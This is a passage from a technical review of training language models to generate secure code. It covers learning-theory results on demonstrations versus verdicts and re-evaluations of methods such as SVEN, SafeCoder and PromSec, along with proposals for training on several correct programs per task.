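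RL with random samples did worse than maximum likelihood on the large dataset and scored zero on the small one. All the RL runs started from a supervised model, so on the small dataset RL erased what the model had learned. Bunel and colleagues also couldn't get good results from RL without supervised training first. Their models were small networks trained only on Karel, so the percentages are of historical interest, but even in this experiment the reference programs were a necessary starting point.

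### Simple demonstrators and simple rules

Joshi and colleagues study the same problem in theory. A rule determines which answers are correct, and a demonstrator, which could be a person, a crowd or another model, supplies one correct answer for each training question. The learner then has to give only one correct answer to each new question from the same source.

No learner can succeed without some assumption about what it is learning. One option is to assume that the demonstrator is simple, meaning that it chooses answers by one of a limited number |Π| of known policies. The other is to assume that the rule is simple, meaning that it is one of |ℛ| known rules, while the demonstrator can choose among the correct answers in any way.

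If the demonstrator is simple, maximum likelihood works. After *m* correct demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's share of wrong answers is at most

6 log(2|Π|/δ) / *m*

With δ = 5%, about 6,400 demonstrations guarantee an error of at most 1% if there are 1,000 possible demonstrators, and about 10,500 are enough if there are a million. The learner imitates the demonstrator, learning to choose each answer about as often as the demonstrator does. Since the demonstrator is always right, a learner that copies it closely is nearly always right.

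This guarantee is useless if only the rule is simple, because a huge number of demonstrators can follow the same rule. Suppose there are ten questions with ten correct answers each, and for each question the demonstrator chooses with equal probability among some of the correct answers. There are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible sets of answers to choose from for each question, so there are 1,023¹⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible demonstrators.

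For fixes collected from repositories, assuming a simple rule seems more realistic than assuming a simple demonstrator. Thousands of programmers with different habits wrote the fixes, whereas the rule against letting a user's text become part of an SQL command is short. A synthetic dataset can be closer to having a simple demonstrator. For example, Chae and colleagues repaired tens of thousands of C files with a few text patterns, which a model could learn to imitate fairly easily.

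### How maximum likelihood can choose the wrong rule

Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail even when there are only two possible rules. Their proof works for any number of answers, and with the smaller set fixed at ten it goes like this. There is one question with 20 possible answers, and the learner knows that one of these rules is true:

- Rule A accepts the answer *y*\* and nine others, *a*₁ to *a*₉.
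- Rule B accepts *y*\* and ten different ones, *b*₁ to *b*₁₀.

Rule B is true, and the demonstrator always gives *y*\*. The learner considers one policy for each rule, which chooses evenly among the answers that the rule accepts. The policy for rule A gives *y*\* with probability 1/10, and the policy for rule B gives it with probability 1/11. After *m* demonstrations, the likelihoods are

(1/10)ᵐ for rule A and (1/11)ᵐ for rule B

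Rule A is ahead after the first demonstration because it accepts fewer answers. More data strengthens the learner's mistaken preference for it, and after 100 demonstrations the likelihood is about 14,000 times higher under rule A. The learner therefore chooses with equal probability among *y*\* and *a*₁ to *a*₉. Only *y*\* is correct, so the learner is right 10% of the time. With larger sets of answers, its accuracy can be arbitrarily close to zero.

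A learner that could choose any probabilities would copy the demonstrator here and always answer *y*\*, but the same freedom can let it answer new questions wrongly. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under one rule only 0 is correct, and under the other both are. The first rule is true, so every demonstration is 0. If the learner may use any policy that either rule allows, it maximises the likelihood by answering 0 to every question in the training data. Its answers to other questions don't affect the likelihood, so it could answer 1 to all of them and still be a maximum likelihood learner.

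It could also answer 0 to all of them. The theorem shows only that the likelihood doesn't favour the good learner over the bad one. A neural network uses the same parameters for every question, so one that learned to answer 0 would probably do the same on new questions, but that benefit comes from the network and not from the objective.

### Answering well without identifying the rule

Joshi and colleagues propose a different learner, which keeps a weight for every possible rule. All the weights start at 1. For each training question, the learner does the following:

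1. It gives the answer with the most support, where an answer's support is the total weight of the rules that accept it.
2. It sees the demonstration and sets the weight of every rule that rejects the demonstration to zero.
3. It doubles the weight of every remaining rule that rejects its own answer.

Nobody tells the learner whether its answer was right, but whenever the answer is wrong, the true rule rejects it and so doubles in weight. The total weight never increases. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstration, so the rules that accept only the learner's answer had at least as much weight as those that accept only the demonstration. The first group drops to zero and the second doubles, so the total loses at least as much weight as it gains.

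The total weight starts at |ℛ|. After *M* mistakes, the true rule alone has weight 2ᴹ, so 2ᴹ can't exceed |ℛ|, and the learner makes at most log₂|ℛ| mistakes. For a million rules, that means at most 19 mistakes. Without the doubling, the learner makes at least 499,999 mistakes on some sets of a million rules.

In the example with rules A and B, both rules accept *y*\*, so it has a support of 2, while every other answer has a support of 1. The learner answers *y*\* immediately and is never wrong, but it never learns which rule is true. Joshi and colleagues point out that recovering the rule from demonstrations alone is generally impossible, but that a learner can give good answers without recovering it. For code, this suggests that a model could learn to write secure programs from demonstrations and still be poor at judging programs it did not write.

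Nobody can run this learner on rules as complicated as those for secure code, because it needs a separate weight for each possible rule. A neural network with *N* 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2³²ᴺ different rules. Even for a small network with a million parameters, the learner would have to store 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ weights, and the guarantee would allow 32 million mistakes. Joshi and colleagues hope that simpler approximations will be practical, but they leave open whether they will be and which set of rules to use for a language model.

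### A demonstration, a verdict or every correct answer

*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares learning from demonstrations, which give one correct answer per training question, with two alternatives. In one, the learner sees every correct answer. In the other, it proposes an answer and gets a verdict on whether it is correct. Plain fine-tuning on secure programs uses demonstrations, while running a model's programs through functional and security tests produces verdicts.

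In one of their examples, every question has three possible answers, 1, 2 and 3, and exactly two of them are correct. There are two possibilities:

- 1 is always correct. The other correct answer is 2 for some questions and 3 for the rest, in a pattern that the learner doesn't know.
- 1 is never correct, and 2 and 3 always are.

The learner needs only one verdict. It proposes 1 for any question. If the verdict is positive, it answers 1 from then on, and otherwise it answers 2, and it never makes another mistake.

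Suppose the learner sees only demonstrations, and the demonstrator never shows 1. If 1 is always correct, the demonstrator has to show 2 for some questions and 3 for others. If 1 is never correct, the demonstrator can show the same sequence. The learner can't tell the two cases apart, however many demonstrations it sees.

The learner can't avoid the problem by choosing its answers cleverly, either. Suppose that, with probability 1/3, 1 is never correct, and that otherwise 2 and 3 are equally likely to be the other correct answer to a new question. Then all three possible answers to a new question are equally likely to be wrong, because 1 is wrong with probability 1/3, and 2 and 3 are each wrong with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

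The example depends on a demonstrator who never shows the most useful answer. A single demonstration of 1 would settle the question as well as a verdict does. But real datasets can also leave out the most useful answer without anyone intending it, for example if every fix to a database lookup adds a placeholder.

Hanneke and colleagues also show that demonstrations are enough exactly when a learner that sees every correct answer could learn what up to ℓ + 1 rules have in common, where ℓ is the largest number of correct answers any question can have. This is because an answer that several rules accept is a valid demonstration for each of them, so it can't help the learner tell them apart, and the learner has to find answers that suit them all. In the three-answer example, the two cases share only the unknown pattern of 2s and 3s, which no learner can predict for new questions.

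### How many demonstrations a learner may need

Even when demonstrations that each show one correct answer are enough, the learner may need many more of them than if it saw every correct answer. Ignoring logarithms and factors that don't depend on ε, reaching an error of ε takes roughly 1/ε examples if the learner sees every correct answer, and up to roughly 1/ε^ℓ demonstrations if it sees only one, where ℓ is the maximum number of correct answers per question. For an error of 1% and at most three correct answers per question, that is roughly 100 examples compared with up to a million demonstrations.

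Hanneke and colleagues prove that some sets of rules are this hard to learn. For ℓ = 2, their construction can be drawn as a grid, say 100 by 100, in which each cell is a question and the possible answers are 1 and 2. A coin toss picks a correct answer for each cell, and the demonstrator always shows that answer. The other answer is nearly always correct too. The exceptions are in one secret column, where 1 is correct only if the coin picked it, and one secret row, where 2 is correct only if the coin picked it.

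A learner that always answers 1 is wrong in about half the cells of the secret column, or 0.5% of the grid. The demonstrations contain only the results of the coin tosses, so they don't help the learner find the column or the row. It can only memorise the cells it has seen. To halve its error, it has to see half of the 10,000 cells, which takes about 6,900 demonstrations from random cells.

Verdicts are far more useful here. The learner proposes 1 in each cell it meets and gets a negative verdict about one time in 200. The first negative verdict identifies the secret column. From then on, the learner answers 2 in that column and 1 everywhere else, so it can be wrong only in the cell where the secret row and column cross.

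### Returning several answers

The guarantees above mostly assume that every demonstration is correct, but secure-coding datasets contain wrong labels. If the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, Joshi and colleagues' learner can still do nearly as well as the demonstrator, but the number of demonstrations it needs may grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that no learner that returns only one answer can avoid this in general. If the learner can return two or more answers and only the best one counts, the number it needs grows with 1/ε again, however bad the demonstrator is.

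Their explanation uses a single question with two answers, one of which is correct. The demonstrator gives the correct one slightly more than half the time, say 52%. A learner that returns one answer has to work out which is more common, and it needs about 2,500 demonstrations before 52% is even two standard errors from one half. A learner that returns both answers is certain to include the correct one and needs no demonstrations.

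Returning more answers has a second, smaller benefit. With *k* answers, the part of the requirement that depends on the number of possible rules is proportional to log|ℛ|/log *k*, so going from two answers to 16 reduces that part to a quarter. This benefit can disappear if the same set of answers has to do well under every possible rule at once, not just the true one.

Maximum likelihood can also succeed if the learner may give several answers. In the example with rules A and B, the learner still answers *y*\* one time in ten, so 22 independent attempts would include it about 90% of the time. More generally, Joshi and colleagues show that when the learner considers one policy per rule, each choosing uniformly among the answers its rule accepts, maximum likelihood answers most questions correctly with a probability of at least 1/κ. Here κ is the largest number of answers that any rule accepts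 for a question, which can be enormous for programs.

These results count only the best answer, so, like func-sec@*k*, they matter only to someone who can tell which answer is best. A reliable check may also change which training method to choose. In the Karel experiment, RL with beam search was better than maximum likelihood when only the top program counted. But the model trained with maximum likelihood had a correct program among its top 50 for 86.37% of tasks, compared with 83.49% for RL with beam search and about 85% to 86% for the two variants that encouraged variety.

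### How far the theory applies to code

When each question has only one correct answer, a demonstration can teach more than a verdict, because it tells the learner everything there is to know about that question, while a negative verdict rules out only one possibility. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. Earlier bounds on the number of verdicts needed differed by a factor of *K*, the number of possible answers, so it was unclear whether having many possible answers makes learning harder. The paper shows that it does for some sets of rules. The number of verdicts needed is roughly the total number of alternatives the learner has to rule out across the questions, divided by the allowed error rate ε.

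If a question has 1,000 equally likely answers and only one is correct, a learner that tries 499 of them and then guesses has a 50% chance of being right. The learner can save some effort by first narrowing the possible answers to half, then a quarter, and so on, testing only those it hasn't ruled out. But it still has to test many answers when many remain plausible.

The guarantee for verdicts with several correct answers also contains the number of possible answers as a factor, because the learner in the proof proposes answers at random. This makes the guarantee useless for programs, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ sequences of 50 tokens. But a language model doesn't propose programs at random. If one in 20 of its programs is acceptable, it needs about 20 attempts on average to find one. A model that almost never writes a correct program gets almost only negative verdicts,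 which may be why RL worked on Karel only after supervised training. Demonstrations can improve a model enough for verdicts to become useful.

The figure of 1/ε^ℓ describes the hardest sets of rules. Other sets with the same ℓ, equally complex by the measure used in the proofs, need only about 1/ε demonstrations. ℓ is also hard to interpret for programs. Renaming three variables can turn one correct program into 1,000, and 1/ε¹⁰⁰⁰ is not a sensible estimate of how many demonstrations are needed. Counting all programs that use the same technique as one answer would make ℓ much smaller, but someone would have to decide which differences between programs matter for security.

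These theorems concern learners that start with a defined set of rules or policies, not trained neural networks. A language model starts with whatever it learned from earlier code. If it has already learned why string joining is dangerous, it may need only a few examples to start avoiding it. Fine-tuning on secure programs may therefore still work, but the negative results show that correct demonstrations and a simple rule are not enough to guarantee it.

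The positive results are also limited to new questions that come from the same source as the training questions. Even a model that perfectly imitates programmers who fix database lookups is not guaranteed to answer correctly when asked to sort by a column the visitor chooses, if the training data contains nothing similar.

### What the vulnerable program in a pair adds

A secure-coding pair contains a demonstration and one program known to be wrong. None of the theorems above covers this combination, so what follows is an inference from them.

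The wrong answer can be very informative. In the example with rules A and B, the only wrong answers are *a*₁ to *a*₉. Rule A accepts all of them, so a single pair rules it out. In the example where the answers are 0 and 1, the wrong answer is 1, which rules out the possibility that both are correct. With three answers, the wrong one is 1 if 1 is never correct and otherwise 2 or 3, so one pair again shows which case holds. The learner that keeps weights could also set to zero the weight of any rule that accepts the vulnerable program. It would still make at most log₂|ℛ| mistakes, because this step can only reduce the total weight and never removes the true rule.

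Pairs work well in these examples because there are few possible answers. Suppose the question in the example with rules A and B has one more possible answer, *w*, which both rules reject, and every pair consists of *y*\* and *w*. Both rules are then consistent with every pair, and the maximum likelihood learner is still right only 10% of the time.

Real pairs often seem to fit a mistaken rule as well as the correct one. The RSA pair, for example, fits a rule based only on key size, because that rule also accepts the secure program and rejects the vulnerable one. The vulnerable program helps only if some mistaken rule the model might otherwise follow would accept it. Taking vulnerable programs from the model's own output, as Xu and colleagues did, should make this more likely.

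A verdict also has the advantage of applying to any program the model proposes, including ones the dataset's builders never thought of. If the model proposes the ORM version of the lookup, a good set of tests will accept it, whereas a pair made from the parameterised query and string joining doesn't show whether the ORM version is secure.

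## Testing what models learned from pairs

Suppose a model trained on pairs now writes a placeholder whenever someone asks for a database lookup. It may have learned the rule that a user's text must not become part of a command, or it may only have learned to write `%s` after `WHERE name = `. In either case, it would score equally well on further lookups of the same kind. To find out which it learned, a tester has to change something, such as the wording of the request or the type of weakness, so that the rule still applies but the pattern may not. The tester also has to check that the secure program still works correctly.

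### Function and security on the same program

The original evaluations of SVEN and SafeCoder measured security on one set of tasks and functional correctness on another. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, measured both on the same programs. Besides SVEN and SafeCoder, they tested two methods that don't train the model. CodeGuard+, from the same work as the benchmark of that name, steers which tokens the model chooses as it writes. PromSec runs an analyser on the model's code, repairs the code and revises the prompt to match, repeating these steps until the analyser finds nothing. Dai and colleagues applied the methods to five open models, and also applied PromSec to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o.

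The evaluation used 1,140 tasks from BigCodeBench, a Python benchmark with unit tests, and 1,201 from SecCodePLT+, which was created for the study by adding unit tests to a security benchmark that had none. A language model wrote the inputs for the new tests, and the expected outputs came from the benchmark's own solutions. A program counted as secure only if none of three analysers (CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit) reported a problem.

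Their strict joint score works like Func-Sec@1, with analysers in place of security tests. It gives no credit to a program that fails a single unit test, so they also defined a softer score:

SAFE@*k* = (1/*k*) Σᵢ secureᵢ · (exp(*p*ᵢ) − 1)/(*e* − 1)

The sum runs over the model's top *k* programs, where secureᵢ is 1 if the analysers find nothing in program *i* and 0 otherwise, and *p*ᵢ is the share of unit tests the program passes. A secure program scores 1 if it passes every test, 0.38 if it passes half and 0 if it passes none. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses SAFE@1 as a secondary measure because the strict score does not show partial progress. It replaces the analysers with security tests, so its SAFE@1 scores cannot be compared with the original ones.

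SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec lowered both joint scores on BigCodeBench. PromSec more than halved them for Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. CodeGuard+ raised them for CodeLlama and Mistral but lowered them for DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder, even though it was given the weaknesses that the analysers had found in the original model's code. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, PromSec reduced the strict score from 32.2% to 24.5% and SAFE@1 from 44.5% to 38.1%. With GPT-4o, it reduced the strict score from 37.7% to 35.6% and barely changed SAFE@1. The abstract of the conference version, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2026), reports a loss of more than 50% for many techniques.

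Almost no method improved either score on SecCodePLT+, but even GPT-4o passed all the tests on only 8.7% of those tasks. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks. The tests may also be too narrow, since their expected outputs come from a single solution.

The methods often broke programs that had needed no repair. This table shows how many of the original model's secure, working programs for BigCodeBench became secure but broken:

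| Model | SVEN | SafeCoder | CodeGuard+ | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 69% | 73% | 34% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34% | 21% | 17% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 59% | 28% | 40% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 84% | 9% | 62% |
| StarCoder-1B | 68% | 53% | 58% | not tested |

These figures overstate the damage somewhat. They leave out tasks where a method turned a failure into a success, and the original model would also have failed some of the tasks they count on a second attempt.

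Dai and colleagues then read the DeepSeek-Coder programs that had gone from working but insecure to apparently secure but broken. In most of them, the flaw was gone because the program no longer included the code that had contained it. This was true of 60% of SafeCoder's 20 cases, 68% of CodeGuard+'s 31, 75% of SVEN's 69 and 92% of PromSec's 63. One program consisted only of imports and a function header. A few outputs from SVEN and CodeGuard+ were junk, such as the word "task" repeated, and some from CodeGuard+ and PromSec had nothing to do with the request. In a quarter of SafeCoder's cases, the program was still vulnerable and the analysers had missed it.

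CodeQL would have hidden most of this, because it rated nearly every program secure, including those from the untrained models. For Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder, it passed 98.8% of programs on BigCodeBench, while Bearer passed 65.4% and Bandit 74.8%. Dai and colleagues say that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of vulnerabilities. In a sample of about 40 SVEN programs that they checked by hand, it missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable ones. Two language models used as judges caught nearly all of the 21, but they also flagged almost every secure program.

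Some of these disagreements are about what should count as a flaw. One task is to write a function that runs a backup script supplied by the caller, and Dai and colleagues count running the script without inspecting it as command injection. A program probably cannot satisfy both the task and that standard. Bearer also wrongly flagged six of the secure programs in the hand-checked sample, so requiring a clean result from all three analysers probably rejects some good code.

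Security scores can also mislead when they leave out programs that don't compile. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models on fixed C and C++ code and report that CodeLlama-7B's share of secure C++ programs rose from 59.7% to 65.1%. That share counts only programs that compile, and the proportion that compiled fell from 82% to 68%. The number that compiled and passed CodeQL fell from 384 to 343 out of 780. CodeGen2's gain in C is more convincing because the number of secure programs also rose, from 403 to 444.

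### Rewording the request

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, reworded the requests given to SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec. By each method's own measure of security, SVEN's share of secure programs fell by up to 13.1 points from 93.7%, and SafeCoder's fell by up to 8.4 points from 89.0%. PromSec's share rose from 88% to between 90% and 98%.

The largest falls came from rewordings that also changed what the request asked for, so those falls may partly reflect the model following instructions. When rewording kept the meaning the same, SafeCoder lost less than three points and SVEN up to about nine. In the position paper *Position*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) call SafeCoder's fall from 89.0% to 86.3% "minor sensitivity rather than severe brittleness".

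SVEN's vulnerable prefix gives better evidence that the method learned a pattern. One rewording raised the share of secure programs under this prefix from 35.2% to 46.3% and lowered the share under the secure prefix. Both prefixes lost some influence, as one would expect if it depended on wording close to the training data. However, Tessa and colleagues compared each method only with itself, so it is unclear how much an untrained model's code would have changed.

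PromSec's apparent robustness vanished when function counted too. Tessa and colleagues ran all three methods on tasks from CodeSecEval, a Python benchmark whose unit tests check both function and security:

| Method | CodeQL finds no flaw | Passes the unit tests | Passes after rewording (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 1.3% and 2.1% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 2.8% and 1.3% |
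| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% and 4.8% |

They conclude from such comparisons that static analysers overstate security by 7 to 21 times. This is how much someone would overestimate the share of usable, secure programs by treating an analyser's pass rate as that share. It is not the rate at which analysers miss vulnerabilities, because analysers don't check whether a program works, and between 37% and 60% of the outputs did not.

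Tessa and colleagues also report a consensus score, which requires the tests and all the analysers to agree. This score is higher than the unit-test pass rate for all three methods, which should be impossible for a stricter criterion, so the unit-test figures are safer to use.

The table has no scores for the models before security training, so it can't show whether that training helped or hurt. SVEN's released versions build on models such as CodeGen, whose 2.7-billion-parameter version solved only 14% of HumanEval's problems before that training. A low joint score was therefore likely regardless of the method's effect.

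### New programs, weaknesses and languages

Li and colleagues looked in the training data for the source of their models' improvements. One test scenario asks for a function that returns an element of an array without reading past its end. CodeGen2 wrote 19 secure programs out of 30 after training, compared with 16 before. Its bounds check closely matched one in the training set, which contained 88 similar snippets. In another scenario, the code has to trim spaces from the end of a string. CodeLlama wrote six more secure programs after training, and the training set contained 203 snippets with a similar loop.

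None of the test prompts overlapped with the training data, so the models had not simply memorised the answers. They did better where a familiar piece of code happened to fit. The most common reason programs failed to compile was undeclared names, which may be a side effect of copying code from projects where those names exist.

*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* tested fine-tuned models on new scenarios for the same CWEs. The improvements often persisted, but their size depended on the programming language, model and scenario. So fine-tuning can teach more than the exact programs in a dataset.

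The evidence is more mixed for weaknesses outside the training data. The SafeCoder paper reports tests of four models on such weaknesses, and only Mistral-7B clearly improved. Chen and colleagues report that plain fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's vulnerability count on what they describe as unseen weaknesses. However, their training data cover 110 CWEs and the test uses all 40 in CodeQL's standard benchmark, so some of the tested weaknesses may well have been in the training data. Their own preference-based method lowered the count from 30 to 26 on the same C and C++ test, so the training method is a more likely cause of the rise than the weaknesses involved.

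*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* reported more consistent gains on held-out weaknesses, but such tests are small. *DeepGuard* has 12 scenarios for four held-out weaknesses, so each scenario accounts for about eight percentage points of the score. SafeCoder's pairs also cover more CWEs than SVEN's, so a weakness that is new to one method may have been in another's training data.

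Models may transfer more when they get an explanation or a related example along with the code. *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on written reasoning about injection flaws, and the model improved on memory-safety flaws. *SEEK* (2026) retrieves past fixes for related weaknesses instead of training the model. Its joint score was 85.2% on 23 tasks covering 13 CWEs for which it had no fix to retrieve. Current models can evidently handle some unfamiliar weaknesses, although some of those tasks may have been easy without help.

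Training on repaired code can help less in one language than in another, even when the tasks are the same. Li and colleagues made their C++ prompts by translating the C ones. Training CodeGen2 on repaired blocks of code raised its share of secure programs by 6.4 percentage points on the C prompts but by only 1.2 on the C++ prompts. A model that had learned a general rule about memory would probably have improved by similar amounts on both, although C++ has its own library functions and its own kinds of errors.

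### Training compared with extra samples

A user who wants better code can also ask an untrained model for several programs, discard those that fail the public tests and keep the one with the fewest analyser warnings. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, used this procedure, called best-of-*n*, as the baseline that other techniques have to beat.

Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques for making generated code more readable, efficient or secure. Only 70 measured any of these qualities besides the one they aimed to improve. Kadam also ran 66 of the techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Of the 29 that target security, 23 triggered fewer warnings from CyberSecEval's rule-based detector than best-of-*n* did, but only six had a higher Func-Sec@1 on CWEval. None of the 29, which include SafeCoder, beat best-of-*n* on Func-Sec@1 by more than the margin of error.

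The comparison puts trained models at a disadvantage, because best-of-*n* drew about four programs per task and most of the trained models wrote only one. Seven of the ten training techniques, which between them target all three qualities, improved every measure of their target over a single program from the untrained model. Three did so when compared with the better of two programs. Training can therefore still help someone who can't generate extra samples or has no tests for choosing among them.

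In a second experiment, Kadam gave both sides the same number of attempts. Kadam trained two Gemma models on programs that had passed their tests, using SFT, DPO or RL. Each DPO pair contained two working programs, and the one with fewer analyser warnings was the preferred answer.

| Training and selection | 31B: programs with a security warning | 31B: Func-Sec@1 on CWEval | 26B: programs with a security warning | 26B: Func-Sec@1 on CWEval |
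|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one program | 44.8% | 49.5% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| None, best of four | 35.6% | 55.4% | 38.3% | 50.4% |
| SFT, best of four | 32.1% | 53.7% | 30.8% | 55.8% |
| DPO, best of four | 28.5% | 54.8% | 29.9% | 56.4% |
| RL, best of four | 27.7% | 56.2% | 28.9% | 53.2% |

Compared with the untrained best of four, every kind of training clearly reduced the warnings, but none clearly changed Func-Sec@1. The margin of error for Func-Sec@1 is seven or eight points, so the test could have missed a real gain of five points. Training also made no clear difference on BaxBench, which has more tasks and a margin of about four points.

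### What a single reference explains, and what else might

The poor results of two early methods, SVEN and SafeCoder, don't prove that pairs are useless. Most of the models in these re-evaluations are small and old. SVEN's losses were designed for completing partly written programs with one of nine weaknesses, while BigCodeBench tasks require whole functions that often combine several libraries. DeepGuard and task vectors, which also learn from pairs, have higher reported joint scores than the original models, although the security half of those scores relies on CodeQL.

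Not every failure comes from having one reference per task. A single reference can explain why a model stops writing other secure programs or uses a placeholder where none belongs, but it doesn't readily explain deleted code. CodeGuard+ and PromSec never train the model on reference programs, yet most of the broken programs that Dai and colleagues examined for these methods were also missing their vulnerable lines. For PromSec, this is probably because it relies on an analyser, which doesn't flag code that has been deleted.

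Small datasets are an alternative explanation, since SVEN and SafeCoder each have fewer than 1,000 pairs. Li and colleagues varied the amount of data for one family of memory errors from 100 commits to 507. CodeGen2's share of secure programs rose from 62.5% to 79.2% in C but fell from 81.2% to 62.5% in C++, and CodeLlama's fell from 77.5% to 73.6% in C. Each percentage is based on three scenarios and at most 90 programs, so the experiment is too noisy to show whether dataset size is the problem. It gives little reason to expect that more data of the same kind would be enough.

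Wrong labels probably hurt Li and colleagues' models, which learned from uncleaned datasets. But Kadam's Gemma models learned from programs that had passed tests, and their joint scores didn't clearly improve. Cleaner labels alone may not be enough, though analysers had judged the security of those programs and could have missed flaws.

Weak base models explain much of why scores are low. Across 13 current models, Kadam found a correlation of 0.95 between scores on recent programming contests and Func-Sec@1 on CWEval. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.9% with a single program and no special help, about 25 points more than Gemma 4 31B. No training technique in the table above raised Gemma's score by nearly that much.

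Weaker models often seem to have learned more about security than their code shows. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes a method in which a model first identifies the weaknesses relevant to a task and adds them to the prompt. On four open models, 91.2% of the resulting code was safe, compared with 64.0% for SVEN and 67.8% for the best fine-tuned baseline. This score measures only safety, so some of the safe programs may not work. But if the models could avoid the flaws once reminded of them, a lack of knowledge can't have been the only obstacle.

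An experiment could separate these causes. It would start from tasks for which people have collected several secure programs that use different techniques and pass the same functional and security tests. Copies of one model would then train on three datasets of equal length:

| Dataset | Tasks | Different programs per task | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 1,000 | 1, shown four times | 4,000 |
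| Varied | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 |
| Broad | 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 |

If the single reference is the main problem, the varied dataset should clearly beat the repeated one and at least match the broad one, which has as many different programs. If the main problem is too few tasks, the broad dataset should do best. Replacing a known share of the secure programs with vulnerable ones would show how much wrong labels matter. Repeating the experiments on a stronger model would show how much the results depend on the base model.

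The final tests should use reworded requests and held-out weaknesses, and record how each program avoids the flaw. *SoK* (2026) distinguishes programs that follow the recommended practice, programs that block the attack another way, and programs that only look compliant. A model that has learned the rule should be able to avoid the flaw another way when the usual practice doesn't fit.

The experimenter could also measure the effect of a single reference directly by comparing the probability of secure programs outside the training data before and after training. For the request to sort users by a chosen column, the experimenter would track the program that checks the column against a list of permitted names. If the model had merely seen too few examples, that program's probability should stay roughly the same. If it fell markedly after training on correctly labelled placeholder queries, but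 less after training on the varied dataset, the single reference would be the likely cause.

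## Training on several correct programs per task

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't require a single reference per request. A developer can keep the same loss and simply add more members of the accepted set S(*x*) to the training data. Few datasets contain them, so a language model usually has to write them:

1. Ask a model for many programs for the same request.
2. Run functional and security tests on each program and discard any that fail.
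3. Group the rest by structure, so that programs that differ only in their variable names fall into the same group.
4. Keep one or a few programs from each group.
5. Fine-tune the model on the request paired with each program kept.

Suppose that a share *q*ᵢ of the training answers to a request are program *i*. The loss is then −Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log πᵢ, and training changes each program's score in proportion to *q*ᵢ − πᵢ. In the earlier example, the model gave a probability of 0.2 to the parameterised query and 0.4 each to the ORM version and string joining. The scores change as follows:

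| Training answers | Parameterised query | ORM version | String joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parameterised query only | +0.80 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Every program from the model that passes | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.40 |
| One program from each group | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.40 |

The probability of string joining falls equally fast in all three cases, but the probability of the ORM version falls only in the first. The model writes the ORM version twice as often as the other secure technique, so with filtering alone it also trains on that version twice as often. Grouping gives the two techniques equal weight. A secure program that the model never sampled, such as the one that filters the names in Python, still becomes less likely.

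### What happens when only one program is kept

In *MusaCoder*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. In preliminary experiments, they sampled several kernels for each task and fine-tuned the model on the best one that passed their checks. The entropy of the model's output, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices, fell to about a tenth of what it had been. With a drop that large, a model that had chosen evenly between two tokens would pick one of them about 99% of the time.

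Cheng and colleagues then grouped the passing kernels by features such as code similarity, syntax tree shape and shared memory use. They kept four to eight kernels per task and drew one at random on each pass through the data, so tasks with many passing kernels had no more weight than tasks with few. They report that this improved correctness while limiting the loss of entropy.

Secure-coding data would need different features. Two lookups that call different libraries but both use a placeholder have the same defence, even if their syntax trees differ. The program that filters in Python uses a different defence, and a program that checks a column name against a permitted list uses a third.

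### Effects on working code

In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the same set of problems with one, two or five solutions per problem. Four larger models supplied the extra solutions. The model solved more benchmark problems on the first attempt when trained with two or five solutions than with one. However, adding solutions also increased the number of training examples. The selected solutions passed only about half of their tests on average, so many may have been wrong.

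*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian, Skobelev and Han, 2026) presents DRY-SFT, a method with a better control. For each problem, a model writes five solutions in sequence. From the second onwards, the prompt contains all the earlier solutions and asks for a different algorithm or approach. Fithian and colleagues then remove the earlier solutions from the prompt and fine-tune the same model on each solution as an independent answer. Jangra and Muresan had found that similar prompting produces much more varied solutions, and DRY-SFT trains the model to produce that variety without such prompting.

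The control model trained on the same number of its own solutions, but wrote each one independently. This training should change the model little, because unfiltered samples match its existing probabilities on average, so *q*ᵢ − πᵢ is close to zero.

The structural distance in the table below is the number of edits needed to turn one passing program's syntax tree into another's, divided by the size of the problem's largest tree. Zero means the trees are identical. The model was Qwen3-4B.

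| Benchmark | Structural distance | First program works | At least one of 100 works | Change in the last measure for the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.072 → 0.264 | 75.7% → 73.5% | 85.1% → 96.0% | +0.7 points |
| MBPP+ | 0.051 → 0.286 | 66.5% → 64.8% | 74.9% → 87.4% | +1.8 points |
| DS-1000 | 0.057 → 0.308 | 35.7% → 29.3% | 50.7% → 63.2% | −3.4 points |

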